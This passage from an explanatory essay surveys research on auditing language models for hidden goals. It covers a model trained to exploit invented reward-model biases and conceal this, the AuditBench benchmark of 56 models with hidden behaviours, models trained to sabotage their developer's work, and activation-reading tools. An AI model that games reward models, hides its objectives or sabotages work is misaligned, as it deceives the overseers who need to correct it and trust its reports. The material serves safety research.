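They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations than try to identify their goals. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

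One reply is that interpretations that work equally well in different contexts often make conflicting predictions about a further context, which researchers can create. Another is that Højmark and colleagues chose which authorities to compare but not the results, since these differed for models trained to please different authorities. Neither reply helps when two interpretations make the same predictions everywhere, and Rajcic and Søgaard may well be right about such cases.

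### Models with planted objectives

Those models were useful for testing the method because researchers knew in advance which authorities the models had learned to please. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used the same idea to test human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The team aimed to train a language model to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows that users would not want this, and to keep quiet about it. Reward models are trained to imitate human ratings and supply the reward in preference tuning.

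First they fine-tuned a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 fictional biases in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not chocolate belongs in the dish. Then they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases.

At least two goals fitted the model's training. It might have acquired 47 separate habits, such as adding chocolate, or it might be trying to please reward models in general. The researchers had kept the other five biases out of training to decide between these, and the model exploited them too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. They also showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, and asked about one of the others. The model's answers followed the new bias more often than they followed preferences that similar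 articles attributed to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Copies that had never read the original documents showed this effect much less, so the model's beliefs about reward models seem to have guided its behaviour.

Marks and colleagues define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including settings outside its training. Because this definition is about behaviour, they established what the goal was before anyone looked inside the model, and they didn't have to claim that any internal state represents it.

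Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fastest, a single researcher, took 90 minutes. The researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which units of a sparse autoencoder became active. One unit responded to text about biases in reward models, including the invented documents. Another team, which used no autoencoders, got the model to continue what looked like its own private notes, noticed mentions of reward models and searched the training data for other mentions. The fourth team could only converse with the model and had not found the objective after more than 70 hours of work.

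The autoencoder unit was a valuable clue, but only to what the model knew. A model that had studied the same reward-model biases in order to avoid them might have had a very similar unit, so the teams needed evidence from behaviour to conclude that this model tried to exploit them. The training data mattered at least as much. Without it, the fourth team could not rule out that somebody had trained each strange behaviour into the model directly. Marks and colleagues warn that their test may have been unrealistically easy for anyone with the data, because a few documents stated the crucial facts. There would be no such documents for a goal that emerged gradually from millions of ordinary examples.

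Others have developed these tests further. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues publicly released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Anthropic ran a blind audit of three models trained to sabotage the company's own work but generally behave normally otherwise.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection, *AuditBench*, which has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. They had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. The agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time using conversation alone, and above 50% of the time with the best tools, which generate a wide variety of prompts and collect the answers. Tools that examine activations helped less, and mainly with the easier models.

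Not all of these 14 behaviours are goals. One of the models gives only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. It might want to please Anthropic, or it might believe that Anthropic's researchers do excellent work. An auditor gets full marks for describing the behaviour, so the benchmark never requires the auditor to choose between these explanations.

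Training a model to have a goal also doesn't guarantee that it will acquire that goal. Højmark and colleagues trained one of their models to please users, but on three of four tests their method showed it slightly favouring the grader. They sensibly attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had moved it towards users. When asked directly, the user-trained model named users as its priority 82% of the time, whereas the model trained to please graders named the grader 99% of the time. But this evidence also comes from measuring the model's goals. When a method's result conflicts with the goal a model was trained to have, researchers need other evidence about the model's goals to tell whether the training or the method failed.

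### Translating activations into words

Some recent tools seem to avoid the problem of content because they produce plain English. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was the most useful of AuditBench's tools for looking inside a model. It raised the investigating agent's success rate from 0% to 88% on one group of models that subtly argue against regulating AI. However, its answers were sometimes too general or too noisy to be useful.

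Something still has to determine whether an oracle's English answer is correct. To train an oracle to report goals, somebody has to supply examples in which the goal is already known, so its answers depend on that person's judgement about what counts as a goal. An answer such as "opposition to regulation" may also describe a subject that is active in the model without showing whether the model opposes regulation or is representing people who do.

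Natural language autoencoders work without labelled examples. One model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have identified the right vector, but it may not explain that vector, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) considers whether such descriptions are good enough for monitoring a model.

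Researchers can also train a model to describe itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned a model to admit factual errors, then gave it a hidden objective and instructions to conceal it. When questioned, the model admitted to having a hidden objective almost every time. It scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the original model scored 0. These objectives were in the model's instructions, so it could answer by reporting what it had just read. A model that acquires a goal in training has no such text to report. Results from AuditBench suggest that this matters. Before being trained to keep the secret, models that had learned a behaviour from invented documents confessed to it on about 51% of prompts, compared with about 9% for models that had learned it from example conversations.

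### Ways out of the circle

These studies offer three ways to discover a model's goal: setting the model's beliefs, planting a known goal for comparison, and testing rival explanations on new cases. To compare their strengths, suppose auditors investigate the assistant that steers customers towards Acme. It might want Acme to prosper, or it might want to help customers and believe that Acme is the best supplier.

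The auditors could set the assistant's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did. They would fine-tune one copy on invented documents to believe that recommending Acme is good for customers but costs Acme money, and another to believe that it is bad for customers but makes Acme rich. If the second copy recommends Acme much more often than the first, the assistant is probably loyal to Acme. The auditors would not have to interpret any activations, but they would need the fine-tuning to instill these beliefs without changing the assistant's goals. They would also need to have thought of comparing Acme's interests with the customers'. If the assistant were trying to please its grader, the experiment could easily mislead them.

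To plant a goal, the auditors would train one copy to promote Acme knowingly and another to be sincerely mistaken about Acme's quality. They could then look for internal states that distinguish the copies and check for the same states in the original. Of the three approaches, only this one provides a correct answer to test a tool against. But the original's goal may not work like the planted one. Højmark and colleagues suspect that a small amount of fine-tuning produces surface patterns more than deep preferences, so a tool that reliably finds planted goals may miss one that developed over a long training run.

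The third approach is to look for cases where the explanations predict different behavior. The auditors might show the assistant convincing evidence that an Acme product is dangerous. An assistant that had been mistaken about the product should stop recommending it, while one that is loyal to Acme should continue. This assumes that evidence changes beliefs and leaves goals mostly unchanged. It also tests only the explanations the auditors have listed. An assistant that is loyal to Acme but suspects a test would also stop recommending the product. Earlier results on non-uniqueness imply that another combination of beliefs and goals will always fit, though many of these are too contrived to take seriously.

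The three approaches work best together. Marks and colleagues used them all. They planted a goal, used documents to set the beliefs the model would combine with it, and tested whether the goal explained held-back biases better than a rival explanation did. When nobody has planted a model's goal, auditors can still set its beliefs and test it on new cases, and they can use models with planted goals to judge how far to trust their tools.

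Looking inside a model can still be useful. In AuditBench, the agent investigating a model that argues against AI regulation usually didn't know what to ask about. When given a list of the model's most active autoencoder units, with labels such as "AI governance and oversight", it guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation and confirmed this with further questions. The agent had to know roughly what the units were about, so step 1 was true to that extent. But it didn't have to decide beforehand whether they belonged to a belief or a goal, because it could use the model's answers to settle that.
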